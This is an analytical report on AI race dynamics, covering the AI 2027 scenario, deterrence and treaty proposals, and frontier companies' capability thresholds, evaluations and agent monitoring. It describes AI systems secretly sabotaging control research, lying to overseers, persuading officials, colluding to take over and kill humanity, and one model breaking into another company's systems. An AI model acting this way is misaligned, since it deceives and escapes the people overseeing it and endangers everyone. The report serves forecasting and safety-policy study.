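| December 2027, slowdown ending | Safer-1 (20) | Diplomats discuss a treaty, but nothing comes of it | Level with OpenBrain, 10% of computing power against 50% |

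### Nationalisation and theft

China's best AI company, the fictional DeepCent, only has models weaker than Agent-1 to help with its research, so it is likely to fall further behind. In mid-2026 the Chinese leader nationalises AI research. Companies begin by sharing information, and over the next year their best researchers join a group led by DeepCent. The group soon has almost half of China's AI computing power, or about 6% of the world's. Over 80% of China's new chips go to a secure site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

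Chinese intelligence also plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. It can probably succeed only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. Stealing Agent-1 would speed up China's research by up to 50%, while stealing Agent-2, which triples the pace of research, would speed it up by up to 200%. Waiting for Agent-2 therefore quadruples the potential gain. If we ignore the months lost, waiting is the better choice as long as the chance of success stays above a quarter of what it is now.

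In AI 2027, China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2. It copies about 4% of the weights from each of about 25 servers, which takes less than two hours.

OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the American government. Defence officials are most interested in its hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse at this than the best humans, but OpenBrain can run thousands of copies at once. AI rises from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. The President decides against nationalising OpenBrain, but after China steals Agent-2 he adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. He also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because China has cut its main site off from outside networks.

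### The government gets involved

Agent-3, the superhuman coder, arrives in March. By July, OpenBrain's American competitors have AIs close to those OpenBrain had in January. These competitors ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain already has the President's support.

By August, AIs are doing most of the research, and the White House is in an arms race. It tightens chip export controls and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees. It also considers using the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain the data centres of trailing American companies, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The Pentagon draws up a plan to attack Chinese data centres as a last resort. In Beijing, hawks want to move against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of American AI chips. Chinese diplomats suggest an arms control treaty, without success.

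In September, OpenBrain's tests suggest that Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging research on how to control AI, because some copies of it get better at this research when testers add random noise to them. A whistleblower tells the press, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee with the company. The committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind.

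At this point the story splits into two versions. The committee votes 6–4 in both, but in opposite directions. Agent-4 is equally capable in both, so its capability level forces the committee to make a decision but does not determine which one.

### The race and slowdown endings

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's. In November the Chinese leader offers major concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that they shouldn't stop when they are winning, and he agrees. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. During 2028 it persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. The two AIs then negotiate a peace treaty that replaces them with a joint successor, Consensus-1. It serves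 the AIs, though people think it will serve both countries, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying. The company shuts it down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research only 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and by December DeepCent has caught up. But the government has merged the leading American projects, giving OpenBrain five times DeepCent's computing power. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with a research speedup of 200 times to DeepCent's 150, and two months later it has a superintelligence that follows instructions. The United States ends up in effective control of a world government.

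### Why a small lead grows

DeepCent is six months behind in mid-2026 and two months behind in August 2027, so it appears to be catching up. To see why it isn't, we can convert the lag into progress at the ordinary human pace:

lead = lag × average multiplier during the lag

A six-month lag at a multiplier of 1.5 equals 9 months of ordinary progress. In August 2027, DeepCent's AIs give it a multiplier of 10, which OpenBrain had in June. OpenBrain's multiplier has since risen to 25. If it averaged about 16 in between, the two-month lag equals 32 months of ordinary progress. The gap in algorithms has therefore more than tripled, even though the lag has shrunk by two thirds. The gap keeps growing because OpenBrain makes 25 months of ordinary progress each month, while DeepCent makes 10.

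With a lag of three months and a multiplier of 50, the lead is

3 × 50 = 150 months, or 12.5 years

In the story, the multiplier reaches 50 in September, when the lag is still two months, and the lag doesn't reach three months until November. The result is still about right for November, because August, September and October, with multipliers of 25, 50 and about 70, add up to about 145 months of ordinary progress.

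The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress, though. With computing power growing at its usual rate, overall progress is about 25 times faster, so three months bring a little over six years of progress at the normal pace.

The calculation also assumes that DeepCent has to make its own discoveries. Theft could remove the lead overnight, as Aschenbrenner warned.

Physical limits might also stop algorithmic progress. If they were ten years away at the ordinary pace, a leader with a multiplier of 50 would reach them in under two and a half months, and a rival that could match the leader's pace would arrive three months later. The lead would then be gone, unless the leader had used those three months to do something irreversible.

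Finally, the leader has to keep racing. If it stops, its rival can catch up, though this may take longer than the lag suggests. A rival that is two months behind and progresses half as fast needs four months to reach the point where the leader stopped. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its lead faster than that because it also switches to a less capable AI.

### From a better AI to a decisive advantage

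A 12-year lead in algorithms is only a lead in software, but a decisive strategic advantage has to hold even against rivals with nuclear weapons. AI 2027 describes several ways to turn intelligence into power, and each requires something besides intelligence.

Cyberattacks need the least equipment, but they need access to the target. The first American attacks on DeepCent fail because its main site isn't connected to outside networks. In the slowdown ending, a more capable AI attacks through suppliers, power and staff, and slows China's progress by 40%. China loses about five weeks in every three months, which widens the American lead but doesn't end the Chinese programme. To be decisive, an attack would probably have to disable China's nuclear forces too, and nobody could safely test whether it would work.

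New weapons need factories, trials and soldiers willing to rely on them. One idea in AI 2027 is a fleet of underwater drones that follow enemy nuclear submarines, ready to destroy them all at once. A superintelligence might design such a drone in an afternoon, but the navy would need perhaps a few thousand of them, and it would have to find every submarine, because missing even one would leave the enemy able to retaliate.

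Even an enormous lead in algorithms may add little to industrial output until factories can copy themselves very quickly, because industry needs raw materials, energy and time. By the end of 2028 in the race ending, special economic zones in the United States and China are producing a million robots a month, and without help from the ordinary economy their output would double about once a year. At that rate, a three-month lead means only 19% more output. If the doubling time fell to three weeks, which *AI 2027* considers possible eventually, the same lead would mean about 20 times as much output. China might start with an industrial advantage because it has built so much electricity capacity.

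Persuasion depends more on access and trust than on skill. *AI 2027* says its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because officials talk to it for hours every day and have already decided to trust it. OpenBrain's AI has this access in Washington but not in Beijing, so persuasion is a better way to take over one's own country than a rival's.

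In AI 2027, whether a system is decisive depends on both the size of its lead and whose side the rival's AI is on. In the race ending, Agent-5 is "wildly superintelligent" by mid-2028, while its Chinese counterpart was only mildly superhuman at the start of the year. Both countries still build up huge arsenals, and the two AIs compromise to avoid a war. In the slowdown ending, the United States comes to dominate China, partly because China's AI secretly betrays its own government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. A loyal Chinese AI with the same abilities might have prevented American dominance.

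This is a reason to doubt that any capability level is decisive by itself. But even a lead too small for conquest could be dangerous, because it could let one side dictate the terms of a deal or make the other side desperate enough to attack.

### Sabotage before anyone wins

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, argues that states would not stand by while a rival approached this point. The rival could dominate them if it succeeded, or cause a catastrophe for everyone if it lost control of its AI, so they would have a strong reason to sabotage the project first.

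The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a rival's training runs, then openly attack its power supply, and finally bomb its data centres. Because data centres are large and hard to hide, the threat might deter any state from bidding for dominance. The proposal includes building data centres away from cities, so a strike would kill fewer people, and stating in advance what would provoke one.

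This makes a capability level a tripwire, which works only if rivals can tell when someone is about to cross it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain goes from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months, and China loses its last spy in the company halfway through that period. If China attacked in March, it might start a war over what looked like a very good programming tool. If it waited until September, Agent-4 would be running OpenBrain's cyber defences.

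Sabotage also tends to delay a project rather than end it, since a company that loses a data centre still has its algorithms. The threat is more convincing if a state can repeat the attack, or if both sides want an excuse to slow down. Otherwise it could encourage each side to hide its progress and spread out its chips, which would make the tripwire even harder to see.

### Capability without power

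Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more basic objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Adoption is usually the slowest. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world on a similar timescale.

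They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its environment. People decide how much power to give it, and in areas such as medicine they have good reasons to be careful. On this view, a country with a 12-year lead in algorithms might have excellent models years before its army, factories or hospitals could make much use of them, which would give rivals time to respond.

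*AI 2027* includes some of this friction. In late 2026 the Defense Department integrates AI slowly because of its bureaucracy, and even in 2028 new medicines move through the regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" pace. But two things speed up adoption in the story. OpenBrain is the first customer for its own research AI and needs nobody's permission to use it. And both governments waive the rules for military production because of the arms race. The precedent is the Second World War, when countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks, though the conversion in the story is about five times faster.

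The disagreement is largely about how institutions behave when they feel threatened. Slow adoption in hospitals is weak evidence of how quickly a government would adopt AI if it expected to lose a war. The objection that adoption is slow is strong for industry and weapons, which need new factories and trained people, and weaker for cyberattacks, which a small team could carry out from an existing data centre.

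*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), treats both the speed of AI progress and the number of leading developers as open questions. It has five scenarios with two endings each. In some, AI automates its own research and improves quickly, while in others progress levels off and developers turn to narrower systems for particular uses. The scenarios also differ in whether one actor dominates development or several share it.

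In CFG's scenario "The Plateau", a shortage of data limits progress by 2026, and models still fail at basic reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's score in research mathematics is hard to reconcile with that date, but progress could still level off later. The speed of progress and its concentration among developers can also vary independently. Rapid progress shared by several developers might never give any of them a decisive advantage, even if all of them reached superintelligence.

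### Do race stories cause races?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous. If officials believe a rival is racing, they have a reason to cut corners on safety and refuse to cooperate, which gives the rival a reason to do the same. A detailed story such as AI 2027, in which China steals American AI and a two-month lead decides the future, could strengthen that belief.

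*AI 2027* replies that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is predictive accuracy. It endorses neither of its endings as a plan, and it offered prizes for alternative scenarios. This answers the criticism of its intentions, but an accurate forecast can still make its own outcome more likely.

The story itself is a better defence, because in the race ending, racing kills almost everyone, including the winners, and the President's refusal to pause is one of the decisions that lead there. The slowdown ending is easier to misread. OpenBrain stops for a few months, then the President chooses a strategy of "We win, they lose", and it works, which a reader who already wants to race could take as encouragement.

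### AI 2040: limits by agreement

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), subtitled "Plan A", is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Lawfare describes the delay as a way to keep the disruption caused by highly capable AI from outweighing its benefits.

Under the deal, as *Introducing Plan A* explains, the two countries jointly regulate AI and move chips into licensed data centres that inspectors can visit. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, based on an interview with Kokotajlo, lists four principles:

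- Buy time, by banning rapid takeoffs driven by automated AI research.
- Make research transparent, by publishing the designs, training methods and safety techniques used in the leading training centres.
- Spread AI widely, so that several companies in several countries have similar capabilities.
- Keep progress reversible, by destroying computing power built after the deal if the deal collapses. Each side holds kill switches for the other's chips.

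Together these principles keep a short lead in time from becoming a large lead in capability. If the multiplier stays close to 1, a three-month lead amounts to about three months of ordinary progress, and even that is hard to keep if everyone publishes their algorithms. The kill switches are meant to stop a country from building up computing power under the deal and then breaking the deal. Like MAIM, they rely on a threat of destruction, but the two sides agree to it in advance.

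In Plan A, development pauses in the mid-2030s at top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Researchers can then use very capable AI to work on safety before anyone builds a superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, each new capability level is a reason to speed up development.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on the computation used in training. Inspectors can verify these limits by tracking chips, without having to judge how capable an AI is. But a fixed limit gets weaker as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after five years the same computation can achieve what would once have taken 243 times as much. The proposal therefore also restricts dangerous research.

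A limit based on capability doesn't weaken in this way, but it is harder to check. Plan A is meant to get some of both advantages by steering developers towards improvements that come from more computing power, which inspectors can see. Publishing research works against this, because a secret project could use the published algorithms too. Kokotajlo answers that a covert site with 100,000 chips would not give a country much advantage when the legal projects are so much bigger.

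Someone also has to decide when an AI counts as TED-AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the plan's openness but objects that the deal has no real decision procedures. That is a serious gap in a treaty built around a capability level, because the two governments might honestly disagree about whether an AI had reached that level, and the one that was behind would have a reason to say it hadn't.

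## Capability thresholds in the safety policies of AI companies

The governments in Plan A would have to agree on when an AI had reached a given level. AI companies already make this judgement about their own models, because their safety policies contain capability thresholds. A threshold is a level at which a company says it will do something, such as tighten its security or delay a release, whenever a model reaches it. A forecast milestone is a level that someone expects AI to reach by a certain date. *AI 2027* dates the superhuman coder to March 2027, for example, but nobody has promised to do anything when it arrives. A company that decides its model has crossed a threshold may have to spend a lot of money or lose time to a competitor.

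According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and twelve companies have since published one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Its original policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards.

Most thresholds in these policies concern a particular danger, such as weapons or hacking. The thresholds for automated AI research matter more in a race, because an AI that speeds up AI research makes all the other dangers arrive sooner.

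### Anthropic: from the entry-level researcher to doubled progress

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split this into two, as Anthropic (2026) records in its list of updates:

- The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to "fully automate entry-level AI research work".
- The higher one was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which roughly means much faster growth in effective compute.

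If a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to identify the main ways the model might pursue goals of its own and explain how the company had reduced these risks.

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. But it said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the policy with version 3.

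Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has no entry-level threshold. It has a separate threshold for AI that could commit sabotage because people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive systems. That threshold covers some of the same danger, but it depends on how a company uses an AI as well as on how good the AI is at research. Anthropic adds that earlier or easier-to-measure research thresholds may be sensible, although it had an earlier one until February.

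The remaining research threshold has two conditions, and either is enough. The first is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which now means that AI capabilities improve at twice the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly be a large part of the reason for this doubling, and progress must also be at least twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect.

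Anthropic gives an example. Suppose that in an ordinary year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows by

3 × 3 = 9

Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute has to grow by

9 × 9 = 81

If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithmic progress has to provide the remaining factor of 27, which would ordinarily take three years. In *AI 2027*'s terms, this is a progress multiplier of 3.

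Anthropic has had to clarify this condition twice. In February the standard was to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers thought this could mean doubling researchers' productivity, a much easier standard to meet because progress usually speeds up by less than productivity does. The April version ruled out that reading.

The July version dealt with a harder case, in which a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress but automated research brought it back to normal. AI would then have doubled the rate compared with a world without it, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should mark the start of rapid self-improvement, which a steady trend does not indicate. But if the shortage then ended, progress could double almost at once, and the company would cross the threshold without having built a better model.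 Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The condition also covers acceleration that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed. The company decided on this basis in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for each danger it tracks. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm worse, while a model at the Critical level could open up new ones. For AI self-improvement, a model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist" agent, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the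 time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, objects that OpenAI never explains what would make an AI scientist superhuman, given that AI already beats people at many narrow tasks. It also points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for dangers in biology and hacking, but not for self-improvement. OpenAI therefore does its own assessment of self-improvement, the capability for which a high rating would be most damaging to the company.

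These levels may not last much longer. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November it published safety measures for three stages of a model's life: research, internal use and external use. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now takes place without internet access, and that staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI can apply measures like these without first deciding whether a model is High or Critical.

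Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, also has two levels for AI research, one for acceleration and one for automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when Google has used it to speed up AI development, resulting in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". The framework gives no number for "substantially". A model reaches the automation level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" working to improve AI capabilities, for about the same total cost.

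Google can judge these AI research levels partly from its own experience, because it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than its own staff to do AI research with its models. With weapons, an outsider might put more effort into misusing a model than the company's testers did. Google reaches the acceleration level only after progress has sped up, so it sets alert thresholds slightly below each level to get some warning.

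| Level | Condition | Unit of measurement | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated R&D | AI could replace all research staff, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Staff replaced and their cost, or years of ordinary progress per year | Security research, full logs of AI development, alignment tests, and a published risk report with outside review |
| OpenAI: High | As useful as a very good engineer assisting every researcher | Equivalent human help, compared with 2024 | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
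| OpenAI: Critical | Superhuman research scientist, or progress five times as fast for several months | Comparison with people, or calendar time per model generation | Safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model |
| Google: acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster | Rate of progress compared with the past, without a number | Security level 3, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
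| Google: automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI | Teams replaced, at about the same cost | Security level 4, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |

A safety case is a written argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The security levels come from RAND's scale for protecting model weights, which runs from 1 to 5. Google allows itself exceptions to the levels in the table, for instance if its security is at least as good as that of companies with similar models.

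### Where the thresholds would fall in AI 2027

The different units make these thresholds hard to compare, but *AI 2027* offers a rough common scale. Its progress multiplier covers only algorithms, or about half of AI progress, so with computing power growing as usual, a multiplier of m speeds up overall progress by a factor of

(1 + m) / 2

Anthropic's doubling therefore needs a multiplier of 3, as in its own example. In the story, OpenBrain reaches that multiplier with Agent-2 in January 2027, two months before the superhuman coder. OpenAI's fivefold speedup needs a multiplier of 9, which OpenBrain reaches shortly before June. Google's acceleration level could fall almost anywhere, because it is unclear how much faster "substantially" is.

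OpenAI's threshold also requires the speedup to last several months. If OpenBrain started counting in June and waited three months, it would confirm the speedup in September, when it already has Agent-4 and a multiplier of 50. OpenAI's other condition, the superhuman research scientist, would be met a little earlier, in August. A few months' wait would matter much less in a slower takeoff, so whether OpenAI's threshold gives enough warning depends on how quickly one capability level follows another, which forecasters disagree about.

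### The commitment to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3 dropped this commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

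Its main reason is competition. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds proved too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. By the time longer laboratory trials finished, more powerful models were available. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Finally, some safeguards that later levels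 might need were beyond any single company. RAND considers its highest security level "currently not possible", and thinks that reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic still commits to delaying development in two situations. Both concern models that cross its research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
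- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

One careless competitor close behind is enough to rule out both of the situations in which Anthropic commits to pause. OpenBrain is in this position when it suspects Agent-4 of sabotage, with DeepCent two months behind. Under Anthropic's policy, OpenBrain would have no commitment to pause, and its committee would be just as free to vote either way. Anthropic does say that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other situations, but that is a much weaker promise than a commitment.

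In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, Holden Karnofsky expects some people to be upset that Anthropic has moved away from "hard commitments". Their objection is serious, because a promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, which is when a rival is close. Without the promise, the policy constrains Anthropic least in the kind of race that people feared in the first place. Anthropic also credits its original policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months, so the change could also encourage them to weaken theirs.

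Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that it warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a promise. But it also means the old commitment was less firm than it looked, which is a reason to doubt other voluntary thresholds.

*Racing to the Precipice* partly supports both sides. Anthropic's first commitment lasts only as long as its lead, just as the leader in that model can be only as careful as its lead allows. But when every team reasons this way, a close race between bitter rivals is very likely to end in disaster. Anthropic's argument is therefore good for a company that can't influence its rivals, but weaker if they might have followed its example.

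### Rivals in the other policies

The policies of OpenAI and Google also allow for competitors' actions. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI would release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that under the April 2025 version, the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Google can consider whether others have released similar models with few safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. It recommends security level 4 for fully automated research, but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it.

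The reasoning makes sense for a single release. If a dangerous ability is already available to everyone, withholding another model that has it protects few people. But suppose three companies are each willing to accept whatever risk the least careful of them has already accepted. The first to release a model without good safeguards then lowers the standard for the other two. A company that expects this has less reason to spend money on safeguards.

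Voluntary thresholds can still slow a company down. In August 2026, when OpenAI thought that GPT-6 Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking, it paused any work on the model that was not being done under a tougher security standard. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach that level and needed stronger safeguards. The threshold probably wasn't the only cause of the pause, because another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause also lasted weeks, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a race.

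### METR's review of Anthropic's February report

Version 3 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In the first, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic gave METR the report and some unpublished material to review. In May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

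Part of Anthropic's evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly worded. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. When Anthropic summarised the results, it counted a missing answer as a negative one.

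Sample size matters. Suppose that 15 researchers, chosen at random from a large company, all say that the model can't do their job. There would be a 5% chance of this result even if 18% of the company's researchers thought it could. With a sample of 100, there would be about the same chance of getting all noes if only 3% thought it could. A blank answer also matters more in the smaller survey, because it could have been a yes, and a single yes would be 7% of the sample.

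The other main problem, according to METR, was that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it automated all of it. A bigger survey would not have fixed this. Even excellent evidence that a model can't replace a researcher doesn't rule out that a thousand researchers are working much faster with it. METR recommended better surveys, as well as other evidence that would give an earlier warning.

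METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. Anthropic seems to have been right about the risk, but it hadn't shown this when it published the report.

That kind of evidence will be less useful for stronger models. The absence of public reports is weak evidence about a model that a company uses only internally, and automated AI research would probably begin with internal use. Reviews also take time. METR published its findings about three months after the report, and at Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress, three months would bring six months' worth of ordinary progress. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic acknowledged in a later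 filing for its planned stock market listing that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration right away and might not notice one in time in the future.

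## Where systems stood in late 2026: Anthropic's automation index and METR's assessment

To judge whether a model has reached a capability level, a company needs tests the model can still fail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning its models scored so close to the maximum that a better model would hardly stand out. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

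### The ceiling on time horizons

METR's time horizons are also unreliable for the newest models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a 50% horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours. In May, METR estimated a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable because its suite has few tasks that long. METR did not consider its June results robust either, and it seems to have published no horizons since.

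The logistic curve behind these figures shows why a few long tasks aren't enough. If one model has a horizon of 16 hours, another has a horizon of 32, and the steepness b is 1, they would succeed on 94% and 97% of one-hour tasks, and on 50% and 67% of 16-hour tasks. With only six 16-hour tasks, the expected result is three successes for the weaker model and four for the stronger one, so a single lucky run could hide the twofold difference in horizon. METR would need dozens of long tasks to tell the two apart, and someone has to measure how long an expert takes on each.

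Jurkovic estimates that a superhuman coder needs a time horizon of a month and a half of human work, or about 250 working hours. That is more than 15 times the longest horizon METR can measure reliably, and Lifland's estimate is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. Time horizons therefore can't show how close the best models of late 2026 were to the superhuman coder level, and the better evidence comes from inside the companies.

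### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which grades the company's research work instead of its models. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0 to AL5:

- AL0: AI is not involved.
- AL1 to AL3: AI has a growing role but does not yet lead the work.
- AL4, "leads": AI can complete most of a task from start to finish, given a high-level prompt and human oversight.
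- AL5: AI does the work fully autonomously.

Claude led under 1% of the measured work in February and 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but no area had reached AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and it acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate AI's work. When Dominski and colleagues had three companies' models rate what AI agents could do, Anthropic's Claude gave the highest scores. If the ratings were equally inflated in February and August, the inflation would not explain the rise, so the trend is better evidence than the 26% figure. But there is no standard method for such ratings, and no other company has published a comparable figure to check them against.

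The index also doesn't measure speed. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads took no human time at all, and everything else took as long as before. By Amdahl's law, research would be

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. If Anthropic's research has sped up by more than that, most of the gain must come from work that people still lead with AI's help.

The two published shares are also a weak basis for predicting later ones. If Claude's share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will be about 51% in February 2027, but if it follows an S-shaped curve through the same two points, it will be about 92%.

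Business Today also reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The definition of the superhuman coder requires 30 agents per research engineer, which a company with 1,000 research engineers would reach with 30,000 agents. The definition also requires each agent to work at a certain speed, which can't be inferred from the number of agents.

Human oversight is limited because there are so many agents that people can't read most of what they do. In August the agents made over a billion decisions. An automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or over 21,000 in the month. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to people. The researchers who assign the tasks presumably check the results too.

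### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

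OpenAI's agents need a lot of help. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore completed fewer than half of these tasks unaided, even if every attempt succeeded. If the hours measure how long the tasks take people, the agents' unaided 50% horizon on OpenAI's own research was probably below eight hours, well short of "a few days". The true horizon could be somewhat longer, because people may sometimes have stepped in when an agent would have managed without them.

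On the common ladder, this makes the intern a capable multi-step agent rather than an autonomous researcher. OpenAI's claim is still compatible with a large speedup, because a researcher who has to help a stuck agent twice a day may get much more done than one working without an agent.

### What METR did at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on speed comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, which lasted 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published its assessment on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it could see:

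- Benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, with sample tasks.
- Figures for training computation, and for how efficiently the company's algorithms used computation and data.
- Staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances.
- The amount of code that staff produced, and spending on running AI agents.
- Internal surveys, and documents on what AI had done by itself.
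- About 15 interviews with key employees.

In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

METR's central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to METR's report, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as it did "between October 2023 and October 2025". METR's own range of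 1.3 to 3 is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because the index might be a poor measure of ability.

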